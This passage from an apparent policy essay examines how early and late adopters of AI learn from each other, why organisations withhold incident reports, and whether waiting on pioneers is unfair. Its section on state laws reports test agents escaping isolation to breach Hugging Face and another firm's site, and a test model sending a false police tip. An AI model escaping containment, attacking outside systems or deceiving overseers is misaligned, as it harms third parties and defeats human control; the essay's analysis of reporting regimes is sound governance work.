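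South Korea passed its own AI law in December 2024, borrowing part of the EU's design and softening the penalties before anyone knew how well either would work. The law sets special duties for "high-impact" systems, which resemble the EU's high-risk category. Its maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, whereas the EU can fine companies up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover for the most serious breaches. The law took effect in January 2026, and the government promised at least a year without fines.

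Late regulators also risk losing the power to act on what they learn. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can control it easily but don't know what harm it will do, and by the time they know, businesses and households depend on it. Watching the EU can help a government learn about the harms of AI, but it doesn't stop that dependence from growing if companies at home deploy AI freely in the meantime.

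### Poorer countries as followers and as test sites

People in poorer countries often get AI late because of cost, poor internet access or a lack of tools in their languages. Microsoft estimated that 24.7 percent of working-age people in the Global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1 percent in the Global South. Like small hospitals that adopt late, people in these countries may get a better version but depend on evidence from places unlike their own.

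A poor country can also have good reasons to go first. If AI in Gans's model brings a benefit of 2 instead of 1 because there are few doctors to do the same work, and the damage is still 4, the country gains by adopting immediately if the probability of harm is below 0.50, twice the limit for a richer country. At a probability of 0.30, it would adopt AI while the richer country waited. But the damage may also be greater if the country has few people who can notice that a system is failing or treat the patients it harms.

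Thailand has far too few eye specialists to check everyone with diabetes for retinal damage. In 2018 and 2019, Google researchers studied an AI screening system in 11 Thai clinics. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reported that the system rejected 21 percent of 1,838 images for low quality. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms that weren't dark enough, and slow internet connections delayed the results. Some patients whose images were rejected had to travel to a specialist, even if their eyes were healthy.

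Google's earlier accuracy tests could not have shown these problems, which supports Gans's view that some harms appear only in use. Later clinics could read the findings and prepare for the same problems. Thai patients might also benefit, since in 2024 Google licensed the system to companies in Thailand and India that planned to provide millions of free screenings.

Kenya had a more successful early trial. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI on a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit and warns them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Those with it made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, but there was no statistically significant difference in how many patients felt better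 afterwards. Richer countries can learn from these results, but a hospital with more specialists and fewer errors to prevent might gain less.

Companies may also choose poorer countries for their weaker rules. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) describes how the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica tested its methods in elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017, partly because data protection laws there were weak. Unlike the Thai and Kenyan clinics, the company published no study of what happened. Voters bore the risk, and other countries learned little about the methods until journalists and a former employee exposed the company in 2018.

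## Whether being followed discourages incident reports

Followers can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. An incident report is a record, shared outside the organisation, of an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. A first deployer might withhold these reports because it doesn't want to help organisations that let it take the risk. If so, deliberate second movers would be reducing the knowledge they are waiting for. But organisations also have other reasons to hide failures, such as avoiding lawsuits and bad publicity.

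### What a first deployer gains and loses by disclosing

A hospital that announces its AI alert has been missing patients may lose patients' trust and face lawsuits. Listed companies can also lose market value immediately. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that firms lost an average of 2.1 percent of their market value within two days of announcing a security breach. A company whose followers are also its competitors has another reason not to report an incident, because its report saves them from making the same mistake.

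Disclosure also has benefits. Customers and regulators may think better of an organisation that admits a fault before anyone else finds it. Other users of the technology may help find the cause, or report problems of their own in return. If they avoid a similar accident, the public is less likely to turn against the technology as a whole, including the discloser's use of it.

Openness may even reduce legal costs. In 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia et al., 2010) found that new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The study can't show that the programme caused the fall. An apology to one patient also gives other patients'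 lawyers much less they can use than a public report does.

An example with invented numbers shows how followers affect the incentive to disclose a failure. Disclosure loses an organisation 3 through lawsuits and 1 through damage to its reputation, and gains it 1 in goodwill. Each follower that avoids the mistake gains the discloser another 0.5, through help in return and less public distrust. But a follower that competes with the discloser also takes 1 from it in lost business.

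| | No followers | Four followers that don't compete | Four followers that compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discloser's payoff | −3 | −1 | −5 |
| Payoff if the law prevents the lawsuits | 0 | +2 | −2 |

The organisation keeps quiet in all three cases in the first row, even with nobody following it. Followers that don't compete make disclosure more attractive, because the discloser gains a little from each accident they avoid. Competing followers make it less attractive, and legal protection then isn't enough to make the organisation disclose. This would reverse if an accident at a rival hurt the discloser more than the rival's success did.

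### Stopping without an explanation

An organisation that doesn't report a failure may still reveal it by switching the system off. Followers then know that something went wrong but not what, so they can't tell whether it would also go wrong for them.

Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an alert is faulty. Suppose also that hospitals drop faulty alerts 90 percent of the time and drop sound ones 30 percent of the time for local reasons, such as having too few nurses to answer them. When the hospital sees another hospital drop the alert, it should raise its estimate that the alert is faulty to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.21), or 56 percent. If it drops the alert too, it's still almost as likely to be rejecting a sound alert as avoiding a faulty one. A short, truthful explanation from the other hospital would remove most of this uncertainty.

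McDonald's withdrawal from voice ordering left its rivals in this position. An organisation can hide a failure completely only by keeping the system running, which is worse for the people exposed to it.

### What economic theory predicts

Firms may also hide what they know before anything has gone wrong. Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), in *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency*, studied oil firms that have private information about an area and can learn from each other's wells. These firms drill too little when they think the area is unlikely to hold much oil, and too much when they think it probably holds a lot. If firms had clear property rights over the information from their wells, they could bargain over it, which could eliminate the underinvestment in drilling. Bargaining can't eliminate the excess drilling, because firms have an incentive not to disclose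 their private information.

Similarly, a bank whose private tests of an AI assistant were discouraging could save other banks a wasted trial by publishing the results, but it may prefer not to. The oil model supports the idea that firms that could learn from each other will conceal information. But it doesn't include embarrassment or lawsuits, so it can't show how much those add to the concealment.

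Work on computer security is closer to incident reporting. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models firms that spend money on security and can share what they learn. Sharing lets a firm reach the same level of security at lower cost, so each firm spends less. Overall security may rise or fall, depending on whether the shared information makes up for the lower spending. But each firm would like to receive the others' information and keep its own, because its reports help only the other firms. Unless something rewards sharing or penalises silence, firms that agree to share break the agreement and share too little.

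Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, found that sharing is more valuable when firms' products are closer substitutes. Competition discouraged disclosure in the example above, but the firms in their model exchange information with each other, and customers value the better security that results. Sharing can then raise demand and soften price competition. A first deployer that publishes a failure gives information to followers that have no failures of their own to report, so it can't count on anything in return. Even in an exchange, a firm may share too little because it has no reason to consider what its reports are worth to other firms' customers.

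Hospitals can also delay reporting because each hopes another will do it first. Suppose several hospitals know that an alert is faulty, and the vendor will fix it once one of them publishes the evidence. Publishing takes staff time worth 1 unit, and the fix is worth 2 units to every hospital. In the symmetric equilibrium, the chance that none of the N hospitals publishes is (1/2)^(N/(N−1)), which is 25 percent for two hospitals and 46 percent for ten. This happens because each hospital can rely on other current users to publish, so it would occur even if no second mover were waiting. Hundreds of hospitals ran Epic's first sepsis model, which may partly explain why so few published their results.

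### How aviation gets its reports

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, began collecting reports of such events in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA began receiving the reports instead in 1976. The resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System has three main protections.

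NASA, which receives the reports, is independent. It has no power to punish a pilot and no airline to promote, so someone who files a report isn't giving evidence to an opponent.

NASA also removes names. Its analysts may phone the reporter with questions before they cut off the part of the form that identifies the reporter and send it back as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy of that part, and it removes other identifying details before anyone outside sees the report.

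Finally, reporters get limited immunity. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and files a report within ten days, the FAA may still find that a violation occurred, but it waives the penalty. The waiver doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and repeat offenders can lose the protection. According to TinyFish (2026), a company that builds AI agents, people have filed more than a million reports and no reporter's identity has ever been revealed.

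Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others report near misses, misunderstood instructions, wrong altitudes and confusing charts. NASA alerts the FAA and others to urgent hazards and publishes a searchable database. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't measure how often a problem occurs.

The reporters are individuals who worry mainly about their licences, not their employer's market share, so the system doesn't by itself explain why competing airlines share data. Airlines do that through other programmes. In one that began in 2007, they pool flight data and safety reports, and an independent non-profit analyses the data without naming the airline.

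One reason for airlines to share incident reports is that a crash can frighten passengers away from flying altogether. *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes* (Bosch, Eckard and Singal, 1998) found signs of this in share prices, but also signs that some passengers switched to the crashed airline's rivals, so a crash doesn't always hurt other airlines. Airlines also use the same airports, controllers and aircraft types, so a hazard that one crew reports today may threaten another airline tomorrow. And a warning about a confusing approach to an airport does little to help a rival sell tickets, whereas a bank that explains why its AI assistant failed may help its competitors much more.

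Aviation also keeps learning and punishment fairly separate. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries and concluded that few reporting systems pursue both aims, because they call for opposite designs. The prospect of a fine deters the voluntary reports that a learning system needs. They count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of workers, and they cite an estimate that FAA systems receive reports of 91 percent of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. That rate is probably high partly because such collisions are seldom anyone's fault.

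### State laws and the Hugging Face breach

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws that require developers of the most advanced AI models to report "critical safety incidents". California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition, which has four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or removes them, and this results in death or injury.
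- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

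Only the fourth category can apply before anyone suffers harm. SB 53 gives the developer 15 days to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026).

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its agents were responsible.

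In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) asked whether the state laws would have required OpenAI to report the breach. Nobody was hurt, so only the fourth category could apply, and they found each part of it uncertain. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but it wasn't clear that they had tried to deceive anyone. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, but the test wasn't designed to make them attack a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest part to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may have to investigate an incident before it can tell whether the law requires a report, even though reports are meant to produce that information.

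The AI governance research centre GovAI reports in its brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that Californian officials later said the breach fell below the state's threshold. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, considered this gap a mistake.

Arnold and Llerena also point out that when reporting is voluntary, companies that offer information face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. After OpenAI's announcement, outside experts wanted to know how secure the test environment had been, how quickly the company had noticed the escape and whether it had seen earlier warnings. A developer that had kept a similar incident secret faced no such questions. Companies that report would face this extra scrutiny even if no other company could learn from their reports. A reporting duty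 would reduce it, because companies would no longer stand out for reporting.

Other developers learned from the breach. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A stricter law would also bind OpenAI's rivals, so a company that has already been hurt by disclosing an incident has a commercial reason to want one.

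The breach is a weak test of whether companies disclose voluntarily, because Hugging Face had already made it public. A similar case began in October, when AI agents that Trajectory Labs was evaluating tried to break into the website of Epoch AI, a research group. Both organisations published accounts on the same day in November. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, says they were open because each was certain the other would publish. When an AI alert misses patients, often no outsider knows enough to apply that kind of pressure to disclose.

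The state laws would not help a hospital that is waiting to buy such an alert, because they apply to developers of frontier models, not to the hospitals and banks that deploy AI. California also exempts incident reports from its public records law, and its emergency office will publish only anonymised annual summaries. Followers will therefore learn less from the reports than officials do, and they will learn it later.

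### What European law requires

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Near misses don't count, because the incident must have led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers have 2 days to report disrupted infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other cases.

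Unlike the American state laws, Article 26 of the Act also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately tell the provider and then the authorities, so a hospital would have to report some failures. For AI that is itself a medical device, though, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU device law has its own rules for reporting injuries.

Article 73 was originally due to apply from August 2, 2026. It covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it depends on the rules that define them. The European Commission has proposed postponing those rules to 2027 and 2028.

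Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have been separately required to report serious incidents since August 2025. OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face breach, according to GovAI. But the EU doesn't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

### Voluntary schemes

Under a 2005 law, American hospitals can send reports of harm and near misses to patient safety organisations, and plaintiffs generally can't obtain those reports. In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommended that hospitals report AI incidents through such confidential channels too. The protection removes much of the legal risk of reporting, but hospitals still need staff to notice a failure and write it up. The organisations can share what they learn only after removing identifying details,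 and a follower may need some of those details, such as the kind of patients a hospital treats, to judge whether a lesson applies.

Competing AI developers also share some information privately. In 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is the kind of mutual exchange that Gal-Or and Ghose modelled, but it doesn't give the companies' customers a record of failures.

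In August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a wider scheme called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which is still a draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential system for collecting security incidents and near misses, warning affected organisations and turning repeated failures into practical guidance. SAFE's members would include companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it.

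Under the proposal described in Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days, publish a preliminary account within 30 days where appropriate, and report on repairs within 90 days. They would have to report unauthorised access to another organisation's systems even if the AI agent had seemed to be in a simulation.

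SAFE's designers cite the aviation system as a model, but the draft lacks some of that system's protections. The table draws on TinyFish's comparison and the Axios report.

| | Aviation Safety Reporting System | SAFE draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Individual aviation workers | Member organisations |
| Who receives the report | NASA | The alliance's own exchange |
| Identities | NASA removes them and keeps no copy | Removal is a principle, not yet in operation |
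| Protection from penalties | The FAA waives many penalties for accidental violations | None |

The Linux Foundation says that SAFE should have independent governance and that no company should control its findings. Independence would help, but it would not stop a plaintiff from using a report. An Nvidia executive told Axios that there had been very little resistance and companies wanted to share. Companies have yet to show this by sharing their own failures. Cawley (2026) noted in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also outside the alliance when it launched in July.

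Governments have mostly relied on voluntary measures too. In October 2026, three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent breaks through its operator's controls during training or testing. The practices cover near misses and incidents that affect no one outside the developer, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. In November, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*.

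### What public databases miss

When companies don't report incidents, outsiders have to rely on the press. The AI Incident Database, a public collection begun in 2018, held 1,200 incidents by October 2025, mostly from media reports. Driverless cars are a rare case where such a record can be checked, because California requires companies testing them to report collisions within ten days.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sources from January 2019 to February 2025. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the monthly figures was only 0.123, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they rose and fell together perfectly. Allowing for late news reports made little difference. Someone using the database alone would have missed most changes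 in the number of collisions.

A follower should therefore not take the absence of news about an AI tool as evidence that it works. This comparison does little to explain why companies keep quiet, though, since journalists may ignore minor collisions even when the reports are public.

### Why organisations keep quiet

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, blames liability for the shortage of incident reports from companies. McGregor founded the AI Incident Database hoping that companies would contribute to a shared record, but eight years later few had. A detailed account of what went wrong is useful to engineers, but it can also help a plaintiff prove that a product caused harm. McGregor therefore suggests that a company's lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements internally. That could make the company's products safer without followers learning from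 the incidents.

Hoefer similarly warns that a candid report can show plaintiffs and prosecutors what a company knew and when. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed only in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay. Anthropic drew this criticism by admitting a failure, and the criticism was unrelated to helping followers.

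The same case shows that a company sometimes doesn't report an incident because it hasn't noticed it. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A hospital may never discover that an alert performs badly unless it compares the warnings with patients' records.

Outside researchers who find flaws have their own reasons not to report them. They often lack legal protection, and many tell only one developer or nobody, according to Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. MIT's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* adds that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen affected organisations could take a day or more. Contracts can also prevent disclosure. Some US suppliers of electronic health records used to forbid hospitals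 and other customers to discuss faults publicly, until a federal rule in 2020 largely banned such clauses.

None of this work measures whether organisations report fewer failures when they have more followers. The evidence that liability and reputation discourage reporting isn't conclusive either, because much of it comes from people describing companies' incentives rather than from comparisons of companies that face different legal risks. But that evidence is about AI incidents, while the evidence that followers discourage reporting comes mainly from economic models and the behaviour of oil firms. Hodgson's North Sea results show how confidentiality changes exploration, but they don't show how AI deployers decide what to disclose.

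Hospitals are the best reason to doubt that being followed is the main reason early adopters don't report incidents. Few of the hospitals that used Epic's first sepsis model published how well it worked, even though most of the hospitals that follow them aren't competitors. Fear of lawsuits, lack of staff time and the hope that somebody else would publish could all explain this instead.

Driverless-car companies do compete directly, but the best-documented case of concealment among them also had other causes. After one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the company left the dragging out of its first report to federal regulators. In 2024, it admitted to submitting a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not suggest that Cruise was trying to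 keep a lesson from its competitor Waymo.

The claim that being followed discourages incident reports is most plausible for banks, AI developers and others whose followers can use what they learn from the reports to win customers from them. A researcher could test it by comparing hospitals that use the same alert, with and without close local rivals. If competing followers discourage reports, hospitals with rivals should report fewer failures publicly, even when they face the same risk of lawsuits.

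## When waiting for others is unfair

Most people would call it unfair to ride a half-empty bus without a ticket, even though it harms hardly anyone. *Moral free riding* (Cullity, 1995) treats fare-dodging as the standard case of unfair free-riding. A hospital that waits while others test an AI alert also gets something for nothing and leaves the others no worse off. Whether waiting is unfair in the same way depends on what makes fare-dodging unfair. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1950s, mostly because they wanted to know whether citizens must obey the law in return for its benefits.

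### The principle of fairness

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart proposed in 1955 that people who follow the rules of a joint enterprise have a right to expect anyone who has benefited to follow them too. In 1964, John Rawls added that the scheme must be just, benefit its members and need nearly everyone's cooperation, while still allowing a few to enjoy the results without helping. Rawls argued that anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme has a duty to do their part.

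Robert Nozick objected in 1974 that people could then create debts by forcing benefits on others. In his example, your neighbours set up a public address system, and each spends one day a year playing records and telling stories over it. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. Nozick thought you needn't take your turn, since you might prefer having no broadcasts to giving up a day for them.

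Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, replied that the principle binds only people who accept benefits, not everyone who receives them. To accept a benefit, a person must either try to get it or take it willingly, knowing where it comes from. In his example, Jones refuses to help dig a neighbourhood well and then takes water from it every night. Jones never agreed to the scheme but owes a share of the work, because he went out of his way to get the water. The listener at the window usually owes nothing. This reply saves the principle but greatly narrows it, since few people accept clean air or national defence in this sense.

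The political theorist George Klosko argued in *The Principle of Fairness and Political Obligation* (1992) that people can be obliged to contribute even to benefits they can't avoid, provided that everyone needs them, the benefits are worth the effort of providing them, and the burdens are fairly divided. A public record of dangerous AI failures might meet these conditions, but a review of scheduling software would not.

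Cullity also thinks people can owe something for benefits they never asked for. Suppose everyone who fishes a polluted lake agrees to clean it except one man, who says he will carry on as before. Cullity calls him unfair, although he did nothing to get the cleaner water. But if elves mend your shoes overnight and leave a bill, you may refuse to pay. Cullity explains the difference by asking what would happen if everyone had to meet demands of the same kind. If people had to pay for every unrequested service that was worth its price, trade would become so inefficient that almost everyone would be poorer. If everyone had to help protect a shared livelihood, they would all be better off.

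In Cullity's final version, it is unfair for someone not to do what a scheme requires if they gain on balance from others' participation, if making similar requirements binding would not leave practically everyone worse off, and if they are not refusing as a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

### Four tests for a follower

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about an organisation that waits:

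- Is there a joint scheme?
- Did the follower seek the benefit or merely receive it?
- Did producing the benefit cost the others something?
- Could everyone do what the follower does?

A bank that installs an AI assistant to save money has no joint scheme with the banks that watch it, and they haven't refused it anything, because it hasn't asked them for anything. In later work, Cullity writes that complaints of unfairness arise only once people are acting together, as when some beachgoers are already picking up their litter and another won't. *Free riding* (Cullity, 2013) defines the term, in its descriptive sense, as taking a jointly produced benefit without contributing. That definition is narrower than the economists' and would exclude most lessons from one company's commercial deployment.

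Even within a scheme, taking a benefit can be unfair only if the scheme aims at that benefit. In Cullity's lake example, the others cleaned the lake to protect their livelihoods, so if a man catches a fish that has swallowed treasure, the treasure has no bearing on whether he has been unfair. What rival banks learn from a bank's AI assistant is usually a by-product, like the treasure.

Publishing results looks more like a joint scheme. The Michigan researchers who tested Epic's first sepsis model published their findings for others to use, and hospitals that publish such studies also rely on studies from elsewhere. Cullity describes a town where leaving shoes outside counts as asking for a repair, and argues that a newcomer who does so without knowing this still has to pay. Similarly, a hospital that uses published evaluations might owe one in return, even if it never formally joined the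 practice. The convention is weak, since most hospitals that ran Epic's model seem to have published nothing, but Simmons argues that a scheme can bind people even if it would survive with half of them shirking. In any case, the practice doesn't require a hospital to go first.

Whether the follower sought the benefit matters a great deal to Simmons. He distinguishes "open" benefits, which people can't avoid without real inconvenience, from "readily available" ones, which they have to go and get. A published study is readily available, so a deliberate second mover that collects reports of other hospitals' failures is closer to Jones at the well than to the listener at the window. A late adopter that buys an improved alert without knowing why it improved has only received a benefit. On this view, the deliberate second mover is more open to a charge of unfairness than the late adopter, even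 though it waits more intelligently.

Cullity disagrees, and his argument seems the better one. A passenger who pays also intends to benefit from the bus, so that intention can't be what is wrong with fare-dodging. The intention to ride without paying can't be what is wrong either, since some fare-dodgers board expecting to pay and change their minds when no conductor appears. That leaves the refusal to pay while depending on others to pay, and a person can do that without having sought the benefit. Seeking the benefit is still good evidence that the follower knows what it gained and values it. This strengthens a charge of unfairness, but it can't make waiting unfair where there is no scheme.

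The burden on others is easy to show when a first deployer accepts an expected loss, as the first hospital did in the two-hospital example. But that hospital accepted the loss to find out whether the tool would be useful to itself. When early use pays for itself in the first year, the followers don't depend on anyone's sacrifice. Writing up the results is separate work that a hospital does largely for others' benefit.

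Waiting seems to fail the last test, which is whether everyone could do the same. If every hospital waited, none would learn anything, just as Public Citizen's seven-year rule would stop working if all patients followed it. But requiring every hospital to go first fails too. In the earlier example with ten hospitals, one pioneer gets 2.0 and the nine followers get 4.5 each. If all ten had to start at once, each would get 2.0, so nine would lose and none would gain. Arneson (2011) makes the related point that withholding a contribution to a cooperative scheme isn't unfair if the contribution would benefit nobody. A second hospital that took the first-year risk alongside the pioneer would be making such a contribution.

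Taking turns would pass the test. If ten hospitals faced a series of similar tools and each went first with one tool in ten, each would average 4.25 per tool, compared with 2.0 in the waiting game. A hospital that skipped its turn would be acting unfairly. But few hospitals have such an arrangement, so most that wait aren't skipping a turn.

The charge of unfairness also fails when nobody goes first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, if nobody produces a good, there is nothing to free-ride on, and possibly nobody has done wrong. If every hospital waits, the outcome could be the most harmful one and yet involve no unfairness among the hospitals. Patients who would have benefited from the trial that no hospital ran might still complain of neglect.

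### Must people who benefit from research take part in it?

The closest existing debate is about patients who use medical treatments that earlier volunteers helped test. In 2005 the bioethicist John Harris argued that these patients have a moral duty to support research and sometimes to take part in it. His first reason was that research prevents serious harm, and people should prevent such harm when the burden on them is reasonable. His second was that fairness requires people who accept the benefits of research to help sustain it. Harris compared taking part to jury service, an inconvenience people accept because courts need jurors.

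Iain Brassington rejected these arguments in *John Harris' argument for a duty to research* (2007), partly because he thought patients already pay for research through taxes and insurance and so aren't free riders. Chan and Harris reply in *Free Riders and Pious Sons* (2008) that a person who pays 50p towards a £10 ride still hasn't paid enough, and that money can't always replace volunteers. A hospital that waits could likewise argue that it pays the vendor's licence fee. The fee may help to fund a better product, but it doesn't buy independent reports on how the product performs, so the reply to Brassington applies here too.

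Brassington also described two flatmates, Jack and Meg. Jack tolerates more dirt, so Meg always cleans the kitchen. Brassington argued that Jack does not wrong Meg, because she would have cleaned it anyway. Chan and Harris answer that, by the same reasoning, Jack could skip his half of the rent, since Meg would pay it rather than face eviction. But flatmates normally agree to split the rent. A bank that deploys an AI assistant for its own profit has no such agreement with its rivals and would have deployed it whatever they did, so its case is closer to Meg cleaning the kitchen than to Meg paying Jack's rent.

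*The Obligation to Participate in Biomedical Research* (Schaefer, Emanuel and Wertheimer, 2009) supports a duty to take part but rejects the free-riding argument for it. In ordinary cases of free-riding, contributing your share reduces what others have to contribute. A patient who joins a trial today doesn't reduce the burden on people who joined earlier trials. Similarly, a hospital that adopts an alert in the alert's fifth year can't undo what patients at the first hospital went through. The objection is somewhat weaker for AI, because the first hospital probably still uses the product. When the vendor replaces the model, a later adopter's report on the new version can save the first hospital some work.

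Schaefer and colleagues base the duty on public goods instead. They argue that medical knowledge is a public good, so everyone should contribute a fair share unless they have a good reason not to. They add that private companies can produce public goods. If they are right, a first deployer's profit motive doesn't excuse its followers, though it did under the principle of fairness.

Schaefer and colleagues' argument also helps to show what followers should contribute. They say that taxes and drug purchases aren't enough because research is short of participants as well as money. Many hospitals used Epic's sepsis model but there were few published results, so a fair share would have been a report on how the model performed. They also compare sick people, on whom the duty to take part in research falls most heavily, to witnesses of a crime, who acquire a duty to testify by chance. A hospital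 that discovers a fault in an alert is in much the same position.

The argument gives less support to a duty to adopt early. Schaefer and colleagues assume that an ethics board has checked the risks, and they insist that the duty does not weaken the requirement for informed consent. Even if Samantha has a duty to lend Robert her tools, he may not take them without asking. A patient may decide to repay earlier patients by accepting a risk, but a hospital that adopts an untested alert makes that decision for its patients. The argument from rescue has the same weakness, because the rescuer is supposed to bear the danger, and here the patients bear it.

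Other critics question how much anyone owes. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín argues in *A Duty to Participate in Research* (2008) that it is a mistake to discuss the duty apart from its social context. One concern is that research benefits the rich more than the poor. Schaefer and colleagues reply that treatments eventually become cheap enough for poorer people to benefit as well. That is less reassuring for a small rural hospital, which may not be able to afford the tool or find a study of patients like its own. It has benefited less from other hospitals' experience, so it owes less. Simmons would agree, because he thinks each person's share of the work should match their share of the benefit.

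In *Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty*, Sandra Shapshay and Kenneth Pimple accept that research is an important good but argue that people may choose when and how to contribute in return. A hospital could likewise evaluate its sepsis alert and leave the evaluation of its writing assistant to others, and it would fail in its duty only if it never evaluated anything.

The debate over tissue left over from operations offers a useful parallel. *Inclusion of Residual Tissue in Biobanks* considers whether a duty to support research could justify keeping such tissue for study unless the patient objects. Contributing the tissue adds no medical risk because the surgeon has already removed it. Similarly, a hospital with a working alert already has its patients' records and the alert's warnings. Comparing them takes staff time and some care with privacy, but exposes no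 patient to a new tool.

### Whom a follower would owe

If a follower owes something for what it has learned, the first deployer is the obvious one to repay. But the first deployer's executives often risked other people's safety as well as their own budget. If a hospital was the first to use a sepsis alert, for example, paying the hospital would not compensate a patient whose sepsis the alert missed.

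The philosopher Ibo van de Poel treats the introduction of new technology as a social experiment, because some of its effects become known only through use. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he lists 16 conditions for running such experiments responsibly, based on the ethical principles for medical research on people. The experiment should be the only reasonable way to get the knowledge. The organisers should monitor the effects, contain the risks, scale up gradually and be willing to stop. The people exposed should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw, and a legitimate public body should approve it. Vulnerable people should get extra protection, and anyone who suffers irreversible harm should receive compensation.

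Uber's tests in Arizona met few of these conditions. Elaine Herzberg had not agreed to take part and could not withdraw, and the state did not supervise the tests adequately. The controlled trial in Nairobi's clinics was better contained and monitored. Epic's first sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals before any independent test appeared, which is far from gradual scaling. A follower has less reason to compensate an early adopter that ignored these conditions than one that took care to meet them.

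If the early deployment wronged people, the follower has benefited from a wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether someone in that position owes anything. In 1975, Robert Fullinwider imagined a prankster who tricks builders into repaving the wrong person's driveway while the owner is away. Fullinwider thought the owner had no duty to pay, because he had not chosen the benefit. Daniel Butt argued in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that even innocent beneficiaries can owe something to the victims of an injustice, since people who condemn a wrong should not be content to keep what they gained from it while the victims go without help.

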